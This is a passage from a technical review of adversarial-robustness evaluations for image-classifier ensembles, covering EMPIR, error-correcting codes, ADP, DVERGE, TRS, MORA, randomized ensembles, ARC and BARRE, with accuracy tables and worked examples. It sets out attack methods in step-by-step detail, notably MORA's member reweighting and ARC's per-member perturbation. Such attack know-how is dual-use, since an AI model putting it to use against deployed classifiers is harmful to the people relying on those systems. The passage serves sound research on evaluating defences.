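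Leaving out a fooled member can be sensible, because the attacker then concentrates on the others. But the attack's objective changes each time the set of winning voters changes, so the next step can undo earlier progress. For example, darkening a pixel might fool the first member, while brightening it would weaken the other two. After the attack darkens the pixel, the first member drops out, so the next step brightens the pixel again and the first member may return to the right answer.

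Accuracy for a single full-precision network and for EMPIR was:

| Attack | MNIST, single | MNIST, EMPIR | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, EMPIR | ImageNet, single | ImageNet, EMPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.69% | 86.73% | 13.38% | 48.51% | 9.94% | 29.36% |
| FGSM | 14.32% | 67.06% | 10.28% | 20.45% | 10.29% | 21.65% |
| BIM | 0.90% | 18.61% | 11.97% | 24.59% | 10.81% | 20.67% |
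| PGD | 0.77% | 17.51% | 10.69% | 13.55% | 10.30% | 11.76% |
| Average | 4.92% | 47.48% | 11.58% | 26.78% | 10.34% | 20.86% |

The bound was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets for every attack except Carlini-Wagner. Sen and colleagues based their main claim on the last row, where EMPIR gains 42.6, 15.2 and 10.5 points. An attacker would choose the strongest attack, however, and if we compare the lowest figure in each column, the gains are only 16.7, 3.3 and 1.8 points. Much of the average comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which ran for only 50 iterations.

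Several figures in the table also suggest that the attacks were not working properly. On CIFAR-10, a single FGSM step lowered EMPIR's accuracy more than 40 steps of BIM did. PGD lowered it 11 points further than BIM, although the two attacks differed only in their starting point. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept over 10% accuracy under PGD at a bound of 0.1, which should leave an undefended network with almost none, so the attack may have had a fault unrelated to the ensemble. On ImageNet, PGD took five steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by only half the bound.

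Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' probabilities for each class and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of the average, so every member contributed to every step, whichever class it predicted. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a bound of 0.031, less than a third of the original 0.1. The true accuracy at 0.1 is therefore at most 1.5%, well below the 13.55% that Sen and colleagues had reported.

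They didn't expect their first attempt to do so well, because the average doesn't always match the vote. They suggest improving it by first attacking each member separately, as a diagnostic, to find out which are hardest to fool, and then using the results to design a better joint loss.

The drop to 1.5% doesn't isolate the effect of the missing gradients, because the new attack also took more steps. On CIFAR-10, however, the original PGD's steps could already move each pixel by four times the bound, so its result can't be explained by steps that were too few or too small to reach the bound. ADP's gradients were sound, and larger steps and more of them removed most of its apparent robustness. For the error-correcting ensemble, extra steps would have achieved little wherever the computed gradient was zero. It therefore makes sense to check that every member contributes a usable gradient before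 running a longer attack.

### What the defences' authors can still claim

Before submitting their study, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences and offered to share their code or adversarial examples. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues don't consider the underlying techniques worthless and say that some versions may improve robustness, but they object that the original evaluations were too weak to show this.

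Of the three defences, error-correcting codes have the best later evidence. Philippon and Gagné suspected that shared layers had made the bits easy to change together, so they varied how many bits shared layers. For 16-bit ensembles on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the most successful $\ell_\infty$ attack at 0.031 was 1.4% when groups of four bits shared layers, 7.1% with groups of two and 26.4% with fully independent networks. Ordinary ensembles of six and sixteen networks fell to almost zero. The 26.4% is less than half the accuracy Verma and Swami had reported for their ensemble, and Philippon and Gagné ran no gradient-free attack, which might have lowered it further. Researchers still propose such codes as a defence, as in *Contrastive ECOC* (2025).

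The case for ADP is weaker. Its accuracy was 0% at the tested bound, so it has no advantage there over any other ensemble. The result doesn't cover smaller bounds or ADP combined with adversarial training, which later studies have examined. The attacks also don't affect ADP's benefit on unaltered images, where the CIFAR-10 ensemble had an error rate of 6.56%, against 6.78% for ordinary training. Similarly, EMPIR still needs less than 25% more computation and memory than a single full-precision network.

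## Diversity-trained ensembles under PGD, AutoAttack and a reweighting attack

ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS are training methods that try to give an ensemble's members different weaknesses, so that an adversarial example computed on one member fails on the others. A single-member attack is an especially poor test of such ensembles because it measures transfer, which the training has already reduced. *MORA* (2022) instead compares joint attacks on ensembles trained in these ways. PGD and AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of many of them, sometimes by a wide margin, and the size of the error depended on the combination rule.

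### What the four methods train for

ADP trains the members to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. It also rewards uncertainty in the averaged prediction. Pang and colleagues proved that this reward is necessary, because without it the best solution is for every member to assign all its probability to the true class, leaving none to distribute differently among the wrong ones.

Gradient alignment loss (GAL), as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe it in *DVERGE*, maximizes the cosine distance between the members' gradients with respect to the input. It therefore tries to minimize the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Yang and colleagues argue that neither ADP's measure of diversity nor GAL's matches the weaknesses that members share, and that both methods leave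 ensembles easy to attack.

TRS (transferability reduced smooth) also makes the gradients less alike, but it requires smooth members as well, meaning that a member's gradient changes slowly from one input to the next. The proofs in *TRS* (2021) start from a Taylor expansion, and a simplified version shows why smoothness matters. Suppose an attacker takes a step $\delta$, of $\ell_2$ length at most $\varepsilon$, along the first member's gradient. The second member's loss then rises by at most

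$$\nabla L_2\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\beta\varepsilon^2,$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change. If the two gradients are at right angles, the first term is zero. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\beta=8$, the loss can still rise by 1, which may be enough to fool the second member. With $\beta=0.8$ it can rise by only 0.1. Without smoothness, two jagged decision boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together and still be at right angles almost everywhere.

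*TRS* also proves a lower bound on transfer. The probability that a targeted example transfers is at least $C-k\sqrt{1-S}$, where $S$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the members' gradients, and $C$ and $k$ depend on the individual members and the attack. The bound rises as $S$ approaches 1.

DVERGE trains on images that expose one member's weaknesses. Suppose the training batch contains a picture of a ship and an unrelated picture of a cat. The procedure is:

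1. Change the ship within a small $\ell_\infty$ bound until an inner layer of member 1 responds to it much as it does to the cat. Member 1 will then usually call the ship a cat.
2. Train the other members to call the changed picture a ship.
3. Do the same with images computed on each of the other members in turn.

The members first train on unaltered images, and the inner layer used in step 1 changes at random with each pass through the data. Adversarial training makes a network stop relying on the fragile patterns that attacks exploit. Under DVERGE, a member can keep using fragile patterns as long as they differ from the other members'. Yang and colleagues say this is why DVERGE reduces accuracy on unaltered images less than adversarial training does.

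The DVERGE paper's main claim is that its ensembles resist transferred attacks by someone who doesn't have the weights. For white-box robustness, the paper proposes combining DVERGE with adversarial training. A low score for plain DVERGE under a joint white-box attack therefore doesn't refute the main claim, but it does mean that low transfer between the ensemble's members can't be cited as evidence of white-box robustness.

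### What diverse gradients do to a joint attack

The earlier toy pair with margins $1+10a$ and $1+10b$ has linear members whose gradients are at right angles everywhere. That is about as much as TRS could hope for, and a joint attack still breaks the pair. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, how much right angles help depends on whether the members use the same pixels:

| Margins | Smallest $\varepsilon$ that fools each member alone | Smallest $\varepsilon$ that fools the average |
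|---|---|---|
| $1+20a$ and $1+20b$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $1+10a+10b$ and $1+10a-10b$ | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The cosine is zero for both pairs, so a training method based only on the cosine treats them the same. In the first pair, the attacker can weaken each member through a separate pixel, so averaging adds no protection. In the second, any change to $b$ that weakens one member strengthens the other equally, so the attacker can use only $a$, which doubles the bound needed.

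Negative cosines would help more, but there is a limit to how far several gradients can oppose each other. If $n$ gradients of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of $c$, the squared length of their sum is $n+n(n-1)c$. This can't be negative, so

$$c\ge-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

The gradients of two members can point in opposite directions, but the average cosine between pairs of gradients can't fall below −0.5 for three members or about −0.14 for eight. At the limit, the gradients add up to zero.

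For linear members with equally steep margins, gradients that sum to zero would mean real robustness, because no change to the image would move the average margin. Neural networks are not linear, so their gradients can cancel at the original image and stop cancelling a short distance away, where adversarial examples may exist. A joint attack would then start with a gradient near zero, as it does against a model with masked gradients. According to *MORA*, the usual attacks do badly on these ensembles both because gradients are masked and because adding up the members' gradients can work against the attack when they conflict.

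### The attacks in the comparison

The study tests ensembles of three, five and eight members, combining their outputs by averaging logits, averaging probabilities or taking a majority vote. All three rules use the same trained members, so a difference between the rules can't come from training.

The study tests each ensemble against PGD, an attack labelled "CW", AutoAttack and its own attack, MORA (model-reweighing attack). It describes CW only as C&W with five restarts of 100 iterations, but the attack is almost certainly PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, because the results are reported at a fixed $\ell_\infty$ bound. The study's PGD probably uses momentum, since one of the PGD columns matches, in all but one cell, figures that a later table labels as including momentum.

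The value of MORA's constant $\tau$ is unclear, because the paper gives 0.1 in the description of the method and 5 or 10 in an appendix. The released code is a better source for the value when repeating the experiments.

### How MORA chooses its weights

MORA searches within a norm bound, as PGD does, but treats the members separately. One iteration goes roughly like this:

1. Run the image through every member and compute a loss from each member's own logits.
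2. Estimate which members are easiest to move towards a wrong answer.
3. Give those members larger weights $w_i$ and add up the gradients, $g=\sum_i w_i\nabla_x L_i$.
4. Change the image along $g$, within the bound, and repeat.

Step 1 avoids the loss of gradient caused by backpropagating through averaged probabilities. Steps 2 and 3 handle members whose gradients point in different directions by changing the members' weights during the attack, whereas SAGA's weights stay fixed. The study measures these improvements separately, so gains from attacking the logits are not attributed to the reweighting. The multi-target version targets several wrong classes in turn, as AutoAttack's targeted attacks do.

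The combination rule determines which members are worth attacking. An eight-member ensemble that averages logits can misclassify an input that seven members classify correctly. If those seven have margins of 1 and the eighth has a margin of −8, the average margin is −0.125. An attack that tries to fool every member would waste most of its effort here, because one member is enough if the attacker can shift its logits far enough.

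The ensemble classifies the same image correctly if it averages probabilities. Seven members each give the true class a probability of 0.73, the eighth gives it almost none, and the average is 0.64. With two classes, one wrong member out of eight can change the ensemble's prediction only if the other seven give the true class less than 4/7, or about 0.57, on average. In an ensemble of three, the threshold for the other two is 0.75. An attacker of a large probability-averaging ensemble will therefore usually have to fool several members, or at least lower their confidence in the true class.

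A majority vote has no useful gradient, so MORA softens the votes. With two classes, a simple soft vote lets member $i$ cast a fraction

$$v_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m_i/T}}$$

of a vote for the true class, where $m_i$ is its margin and $T$ is a temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, $v_i$ approaches an ordinary vote of 0 or 1. The gradient of $v_i$ is $v_i(1-v_i)\nabla m_i/T$, so members near their decision boundary get the most weight.

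Suppose three members have margins $1-10a$, $1-10a$ and $5+30a$, and the attacker can change $a$ by at most 0.15. The third member is confident but steep. Two ways of weighting the members give these results:

| Weighting | Weights of the three members | Change to $a$ | Margins afterwards | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.15 | 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 | right, 3–0 |
| Soft vote, $T=1$ | 30 : 30 : 1 | +0.15 | −0.5, −0.5, 9.5 | wrong, 2–1 |

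With equal weights, the steep third member determines the attack's direction, and the attack strengthens the correct votes of the two members it could have fooled. Attacking the soft vote gives the third member almost no weight, so the attack fools the other two and wins the majority. At temperature $T=10$, the three weights are almost equal, and the attack again moves in the wrong direction. At $T=0.05$, the votes of the first two members round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so their computed gradient is zero and the attack can't start.

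### Eight members without adversarial training

With an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, most of the defences in the study had an accuracy of zero or close to it under MORA. On CIFAR-100, a bound of 0.01 was enough. DVERGE with eight members held out better, at least when it averaged probabilities:

| Attack on eight-member DVERGE, averaged probabilities, $\varepsilon=0.02$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
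| PGD | 26.7% |
| CW | 26.7% |
| AutoAttack | 23.0% |
| MORA, multi-target | 16.9% |

More than a third of the images that withstand PGD are not robust. AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for some of them, but robust accuracy is another 6.1 points lower under MORA. All four attacks had access to every member, so the gap comes entirely from how well they search for adversarial examples.

Accuracy is the same under PGD and CW, so replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss didn't strengthen the attack overall, although the two attacks may have failed on different images. In a probability-averaging ensemble, a margin loss can't undo each member's softmax if the attack computes the loss from the averaged output. That would explain why CW did no better than PGD, and may explain part of AutoAttack's shortfall.

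A single-member attack would probably have given a far higher accuracy. Yang and colleagues say that DVERGE nearly eliminates the transfer of adversarial examples between its members. An example computed on one member would then leave the other seven mostly right, and one wrong member rarely changes the prediction when the probabilities of all eight are averaged. The ensemble's accuracy under this attack could therefore be close to its accuracy on unaltered images, even though its worst-case accuracy is at most 16.9%.

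The number of members complicates the comparison. Yang and colleagues report that DVERGE becomes more robust as members are added and the evaluation stays the same. But an attack with a fixed number of steps may be weaker against eight conflicting members than against three, in which case some of the improvement would come from the attack. Results from Pang and colleagues also suggest this. Under their ten-step PGD with a bound of 0.01, accuracy was:

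| Number of members | Ordinary ensemble | ADP ensemble | ADP's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.4% | 48.4% | 25.0 points |
| 5 | 37.4% | 44.2% | 6.8 points |

Adding two members raised the ordinary ensemble's accuracy by 14 points, although nothing in its training encouraged diversity. With five members, ADP lost most of its advantage over an ordinary ensemble. Independent researchers later reduced the three-member ADP ensemble to 0% accuracy at the same bound, so the original attack's ten short steps were inadequate for that ensemble and may have been inadequate for the five-member ensembles too.

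### Three adversarially trained members

The pattern changes when DVERGE is combined with adversarial training. For a three-member ensemble with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.03, the *MORA* study gives these figures:

| Combination rule | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 44.9% | 42.7% |
| Majority vote | 55.4% | 40.0% |

Multi-target MORA lowers the vote's accuracy slightly further, to 38.2%.

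When the ensemble averages probabilities, PGD comes within 2.2 points of AutoAttack, a gap similar to those on single adversarially trained networks. Adversarially trained members are probably less confident, which preserves more of the gradient. They are also trained to resist direct attacks, which leaves fewer weaknesses for a reweighting attack to exploit.

The comparison with the eight-member ensemble doesn't show how much of this is due to adversarial training, because the number of members and the bound also changed. A cleaner test would attack three-member DVERGE with and without adversarial training at the same bound. Still, the agreement between PGD and AutoAttack makes 42.7% a more credible estimate than the 23.0% AutoAttack gave for the other ensemble.

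Under PGD, voting appears 10.5 points more robust than averaging the same members, but under AutoAttack it is 2.7 points behind. All of these figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that voting is worse. They do show that its apparent advantage came from the attack, since the vote's worst-case accuracy is at most 38.2%, not 55.4%.

The table doesn't show which part of AutoAttack found the extra errors. Square is a plausible candidate because it needs no gradients. Whichever part it was, adversarially training the members doesn't make PGD reliable on a combination rule that blocks the gradient. Scoring the vote on the images PGD produced for the averaged probabilities would have provided a check without requiring another attack.

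Adversarial training can also hide how little a diversity method contributes. Pang and colleagues combined adversarial training with ADP and reported 36.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD at a bound of 0.02, against 32.8% for adversarial training alone. This 3.4-point gain is small compared with the errors in accuracy measured with such short attacks. Bui and colleagues later tested ADP with AutoAttack and found no gain.

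### How recent ensemble studies evaluate themselves

RobustBench treats each ensemble as a single classifier and evaluates it with AutoAttack. It also lists a lower accuracy if another attack has produced one. A 2024 entry that combines a ResNet-152 with a WideResNet-70-16 has 70.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its developers measured 69.71% with Adaptive AutoAttack, and the leaderboard uses that figure. A related entry adds a third network that controls the mixing. It has 68.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the leaderboard lists no lower figure.

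Both entries rely on a robust base classifier trained with 50 million synthetic images. The first entry's gap of 0.37 points is much smaller than the 6.1 points for eight-member DVERGE. This fits the pattern that AutoAttack does better on ensembles with robust members. But the evidence is weak, because Adaptive AutoAttack is a different attack from MORA and there are only two entries, which share much of their design.

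Some ensemble studies from 2026 still attack one network at a time, including Sadig and colleagues' study and one on network intrusion detectors. Neither could have used MORA in these tests, because the attack needs gradients from several members. The omission is less serious because the intrusion study claims only to measure transfer, and Sadig and colleagues base their main claim on certificates.

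## Ensembles that draw one member at random

An ensemble that draws a member at random runs only one network per query, so it needs no more computation per query than a single network. A white-box attacker knows every member's weights and how likely each member is to be drawn, but has to choose the changed image before the draw.

If member $i$ answers with probability $\alpha_i$, whatever the image, the expected accuracy on a changed image $x'$ is the total probability of the members that classify it correctly. Expected robust accuracy averages the lowest value the attacker can reach on each test image:

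$$R^*_\alpha=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ \min_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x_k)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\mathbb 1\big[f_i(x')=y_k\big].$$

An evaluator can compute the inner sum exactly by running every member once, without the repeated draws that AutoAttack's randomised version uses. A real attack may miss the minimum, so the measured figure is again an upper bound.

With two equally likely members, a change that fools one leaves 50% expected accuracy, and a change that fools both leaves 0%. An attack on one member can therefore succeed on every image and still leave the ensemble at 50%, so the ensemble's robustness depends on how many members a *single* change fools. In the toy pair with margins $1+10a$ and $1-10a$, no change fools both members, so the worst-case expected accuracy is 50%. Averaging the same margins gave 100%, so a random draw can be less robust than averaging.

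The measure is based on a single attempt by the attacker. If a changed image fools one of two members, an attacker who can submit it five times will fool the ensemble at least once with probability 97%.

### A two-member defence

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers does better against the worst-case attack. The proof covers two-class problems and an attacker who is penalized slightly for changing images. In their illustration, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points, and adversarial training lowers this to seven. Randomly using a second classifier half the time makes six of the original eight attacks succeed only half the time, but it also creates three new attacks that succeed half the time, so the expected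 number of successes is $2+3+1.5=6.5$.

They built a mixture of neural networks in three steps:

1. Train the first member adversarially, using 20-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.031.
2. Compute adversarial examples against it for the whole training set, and train the second member on them in the ordinary way.
3. Draw the first member with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

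The second member learns to be right on images that fool the first, but nothing in its training protects it from attacks on itself.

To test the mixture, Pinot and colleagues combined the members' outputs, weighted by their probabilities, into one objective. They ran PGD for 100 steps of 2/255, and also the full Carlini-Wagner attack with three $\ell_2$ thresholds. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was:

| | No attack | PGD, $\varepsilon=8/255$ | C-W, 0.4 | C-W, 0.6 | C-W, 0.8 |
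|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 83% | 42% | 60% | 47% | 35% |
| Two-member mixture | 80% | 55% | 60% | 57% | 53% |

The PGD steps add up to 25 times the bound, so the 55% accuracy can't be explained by an attack that couldn't move far enough. The table suggests that this figure is too high. If the first member was as robust as the single network, PGD on that member alone would leave it right on 42% of the images. Even if the second member were right on every image, the mixture's expected accuracy would be at most $0.8\times42\%+0.2\times100\%=53.6\%$, which is lower than the 55% found by attacking both members.

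### Averaging probabilities instead of logits

Two groups broke the defence independently in 2022. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, changed what the attack averages. They describe the original attack as raising the cross-entropy of the averaged logits. Their own attack raises the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities, with each member weighted by its chance of answering. With their own nine-layer networks in the mixture, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

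| Images | Mixture's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.08% |
| Attacked through averaged logits | 60.72% |
| Attacked through the first member only | 54.60% |
| Attacked through averaged probabilities | 37.37% |

A single adversarially trained network of the same design kept 45.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so the mixture was weaker. The third row confirms that attacking one member was more effective than the original joint attack.

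Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the attack mixing logits when the ensemble mixes predictions. When the members are confident, their probabilities for the true class are close to 0 or 1, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is close to the expected accuracy. Averaging logits can lead the attack in a different direction. Suppose the members have margins $1+10a$ and $8-50a$ and are drawn with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the attacker can change $a$ by up to 0.15. The average margin is $2.4-2a$, so the attack on the logits raises $a$ to 0.15. The margins become 2.5 and 0.5, and both members are still right. An attack on the averaged probabilities gives the confident second member almost no weight, so it lowers $a$ to −0.15, which fools the first member and leaves 20% expected accuracy.

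### Why an averaged gradient can fail

The other 2022 re-attack, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* by Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag, argues that averaging is the wrong approach even for linear members. It studies PGD on the expected loss, the average of the members' losses weighted by their drawing probabilities. The gradient of this loss blends the members' gradients, so for linear members each step is the one PGD would take against a single linear classifier with blended weights. That classifier may not belong to the ensemble, so fooling it may not fool any member.

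The proof uses two equally likely members with opposite weights, like the toy pair $1+10a$ and $1-10a$. At $a=0$ the two gradients cancel, so the attack never moves, although any change beyond 0.1 in either direction would fool one member. This example is a rather weak explanation of failures in practice. If $a$ starts even slightly above or below zero, the expected loss rises as $a$ moves further away, so an ordinary random start avoids the problem.

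Another of their examples, which they give as a drawing, describes a more stubborn problem. A numerical version uses the toy pair $1+10a$ and $1+10b$, with equal probabilities and an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.12:

| Change to $a$, $b$ | Margins | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.31 | 100% |
| −0.085, −0.085 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.62 | 100% |
| −0.12, 0 | −0.2, 1 | 0.56 | 50% |

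The attack splits its budget between the members and fools neither. More steps or restarts don't help, because this split has the highest expected loss. Averaging probabilities leads to the same compromise, since the split lowers the average probability of the true class to 0.54, while fooling one member lowers it only to 0.59. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, the attack wouldn't need to compromise on this pair, because it could change both pixels by the full amount. Compromises weaken an $\ell_\infty$ attack when fooling different members requires changing the same pixels in opposite directions.

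Restarts did not help on real networks. For a mixture of two small ResNets built with Pinot and colleagues' method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.10% under PGD on the expected loss, 62.80% when PGD began from a random point and 62.95% with ten restarts. The evaluation evidently kept the restart with the highest loss for each image. If it had kept the one with the lowest expected accuracy, additional restarts could not have raised the measured accuracy.

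### One change, revised for each member

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), gives up the averaged loss and works on expected accuracy directly:

1. Order the members from most to least likely to answer.
2. Treat the next member as linear around the current image, and find the distance and direction to its nearest decision boundary.
3. Add a move in that direction to the change built so far, and rescale the result to the allowed size.
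4. Run every member on the new image. Keep the new change if expected accuracy is no higher than before, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Continue with the next member.

The size of the move in step 3 depends on the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is within reach and the member is linear, the move is large enough to fool that member regardless of the earlier change. For neural networks, ARC repeats the pass with a new linear approximation each time, and the CIFAR-10 experiments used 20 passes.

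In the example with an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.12, ARC first sets $a=-0.12$ and fools the first member. When it attacks the second member, it changes the image to $a\approx-0.023$, $b\approx-0.118$, which fools the second member but no longer fools the first. Expected accuracy stays at 50%, so ARC keeps the new change. Fooling both members would take a change of length 0.141, which exceeds the bound, so no allowed attack can reduce expected accuracy below 50%.

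Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear members that all classify the original image correctly, ARC always finds a change that fools at least one of them if such a change exists, but it may not find the best one. For example, with a bound of 0.15, a single pass of ARC ends at about $a=-0.066$, $b=-0.135$, where only the second member is wrong, while PGD on the expected loss ends at $a=b=-0.106$ and fools both. Repeated passes might correct this in a network, but the example is a good reason to run both attacks and keep the lower expected accuracy for each image.

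ARC is a joint attack, although each step uses the gradient of one member. It carries one shared perturbation from member to member and checks the ensemble's expected accuracy after every step. An attack on a single member does neither. Attacking each member separately and adding up the successes cannot replace a joint attack, because the separate attacks produce different images and the attacker can submit only one.

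### ARC against PGD on the expected loss

Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the two-member defence on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They chose the drawing probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under PGD on the expected loss, which consistently meant drawing the first member about 90% of the time. The $\ell_\infty$ bound was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others:

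| Dataset | First member alone, PGD | First member alone, ARC | Mixture, PGD on expected loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

On CIFAR-10, measured robustness was 14 to 20 points lower under ARC than under the other attack for all five architectures tested with $\ell_\infty$ bounds, and 4 to 14 points lower with $\ell_2$ bounds.

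Separate attacks on the two members would already have exposed most of this. PGD reduced the second member's own accuracy to zero on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can therefore target the first member on the 54.34% of images where that works, and the second member on the rest. With a 90% chance of drawing the first member, expected accuracy is at most

$$0.9\times45.66\%+0.1\times54.34\%\approx46.5\%,$$

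far below the 61.10% under PGD on the expected loss. The further drop to 40.71% probably comes both from ARC's greater strength against the first member and from changes that fool the two members together.

Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the mixture is less robust than its first member alone, but they compare the mixture under ARC with the single network under PGD. When ARC attacks both, the mixture is only 0.9 to 1.7 points behind on three datasets and appears to be 3 points ahead on SVHN. That lead can't be real, because the same calculation, with the first member's ARC score of 49.01%, gives an upper limit of about 49.2% for the mixture. ARC must have missed perturbations that attacks on single members had found, so some of its scores are too high as well.

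The same study compared ARC with simpler attacks on the CIFAR-10 mixture while varying the drawing probabilities. Replacing the expected loss with averaged logits made little or no difference. When the first member was drawn at least 80% of the time, attacking it alone worked better than any averaged PGD or Carlini-Wagner attack. ARC was the strongest attack at every setting, and under ARC the best choice was to use only the first member.

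Members trained for low transfer gave an even larger gap. Dbouk and Shanbhag drew with equal probability from three published DVERGE networks, each of which correctly classified about 87% of the examples computed on another member but none of those computed on itself. At a bound of 8/255, three kinds of attack would give very different pictures of this ensemble:

| Attack | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
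| PGD on one member, estimated from the transfer rates | about 58% |
| PGD on the expected loss | 43.36% |
| ARC | 14.88% |

An accuracy of 14.88% means that, after a single perturbation of each input, an average of about 0.45 of the three members still classified it correctly. The results of the two attacks differed much less for networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained adversarially and independently. Drawing at random from eight such networks, instead of using just one, improved robustness by less than 3 percentage points under an $\ell_2$ bound.

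### What a random draw can gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when drawing at random helps at all. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the true robust accuracies of two members, and let $P$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member but can't fool both with one change. Drawing the members equally often gives a robust accuracy of

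$$\tfrac12\,(R_1+R_2+P),$$

which beats the better member only if $P>|R_1-R_2|$. Two members with 50% robust accuracy each and $P=30\%$ would reach 65%. If the condition fails, the defender does at least as well by always using the better member.

No other split can be the single best choice for two members, so the apparent optimum near 90% suggests that the attack used to find it was faulty. The two-member defence is also at a disadvantage because its second member has no robustness of its own. With the first member at 45.66%, $P$ would have to exceed 45.66% and could not exceed 54.34%.

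For any number of members, let $b_k$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool the $k$-th most robust one. Whatever the drawing probabilities,

$$1-b_n\ \le\ R^*_\alpha\ \le\ 1-\min_k\frac{b_k}{k}.$$

An ensemble that draws one member at random has at least the robust accuracy of its worst member. This limit doesn't hold for averaging logits. For example, if two members have margins of 2 and −6 on one image and −6 and 2 on another, each member is right on one of the two images, and a random draw is right half the time. But the average margin is −2 on both images, so the averaging ensemble gets both wrong.

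The upper limit is a quick check on published results. For the CIFAR-10 mixture, $b_1=54.34\%$ and $b_2=100\%$, so no choice of drawing probabilities could give more than 50% robust accuracy, and the 61.10% reported under PGD on the expected loss was impossible. The limit is loose for members of similar strength. Five members with 42% robust accuracy each could reach 88.4%, but only if no change to an input fooled two of them at once.

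Real ensembles come nowhere near that. BARRE, a training method by Dbouk and Shanbhag, starts from an adversarially trained network and adds members one by one. Each new member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples computed against the whole ensemble, including itself, so it can't end up defenceless like the second member of the earlier mixture. On CIFAR-10, one small ResNet kept 41.99% accuracy under ARC. A random draw from five independently trained networks kept 45.77%, and a draw from five BARRE members kept 47.35%. More than two thirds of BARRE's improvement over the single network therefore came from having several robust networks to draw from.

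With four members, BARRE had 46.44% robust accuracy, about the same as the 46.34% of an averaging ensemble trained by Zhang and colleagues' method. BARRE used a quarter as much computation per prediction.

The follow-up also compared attacks on ensembles with equal drawing probabilities. All the attacks target the whole ensemble, and all but Carlini-Wagner use an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255:

| Attack | Five independent ResNet-20s | Five BARRE ResNet-20s | Four BARRE ResNet-18s |
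|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.48% | 59.53% | 66.39% |
| PGD, expected loss | 49.31% | 49.79% | 54.52% |
| PGD, averaged probabilities | 49.34% | 49.75% | 54.07% |
| ARC | 46.73% | 48.05% | 53.62% |
| ARC, members in random order | 45.77% | 47.35% | 52.13% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\ell_2$ threshold of 2 | 56.18% | 58.96% | 60.23% |

When every member is robust, PGD on the expected loss comes within 2 to 4 points of the strongest attack, whereas the gap is 20 points for the lopsided mixture. Averaging probabilities hardly helps here, so the large effect Zhang and colleagues found probably depended on the imbalance between the two members. Visiting the members in random order lowers accuracy by another 0.7 to 1.5 points, because a fixed order can favour some members.

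The accuracies in the Carlini-Wagner row must be too high, even though that row uses a different norm. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ bound of 2 allows every image that the $\ell_\infty$ attacks could use, so worst-case accuracy at that bound can't exceed the figures for ARC in random order, which are 8 to 12 points lower than those in the Carlini-Wagner row.

Training on examples from a better attack doesn't necessarily make an ensemble more robust. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained a second member on ARC examples instead of PGD examples, the ensemble was more accurate on unaltered test images. It also looked far more robust on the training set, but it was much less robust on the test set. They suspect that what a network learns from ARC examples doesn't carry over well to new images. ARC also needs usable gradients to find each boundary, so a good score under it would be weak evidence of robustness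 for a random draw among models that mask their gradients.

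## High AutoAttack scores that adaptive attacks removed

AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of a random ensemble whose members mask gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built such an ensemble from three networks in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. On CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, it kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack adapted to its design.

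### A front end that spoils the gradient

Each member consists of an ordinary classifier and a small denoising network, the front end, which processes the image first. Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial examples, using a tiny learning rate and at most one pass through the data. The trained front end returns almost the same image it receives, so accuracy on unaltered images hardly changes, but gradient attacks stop working. For a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was:

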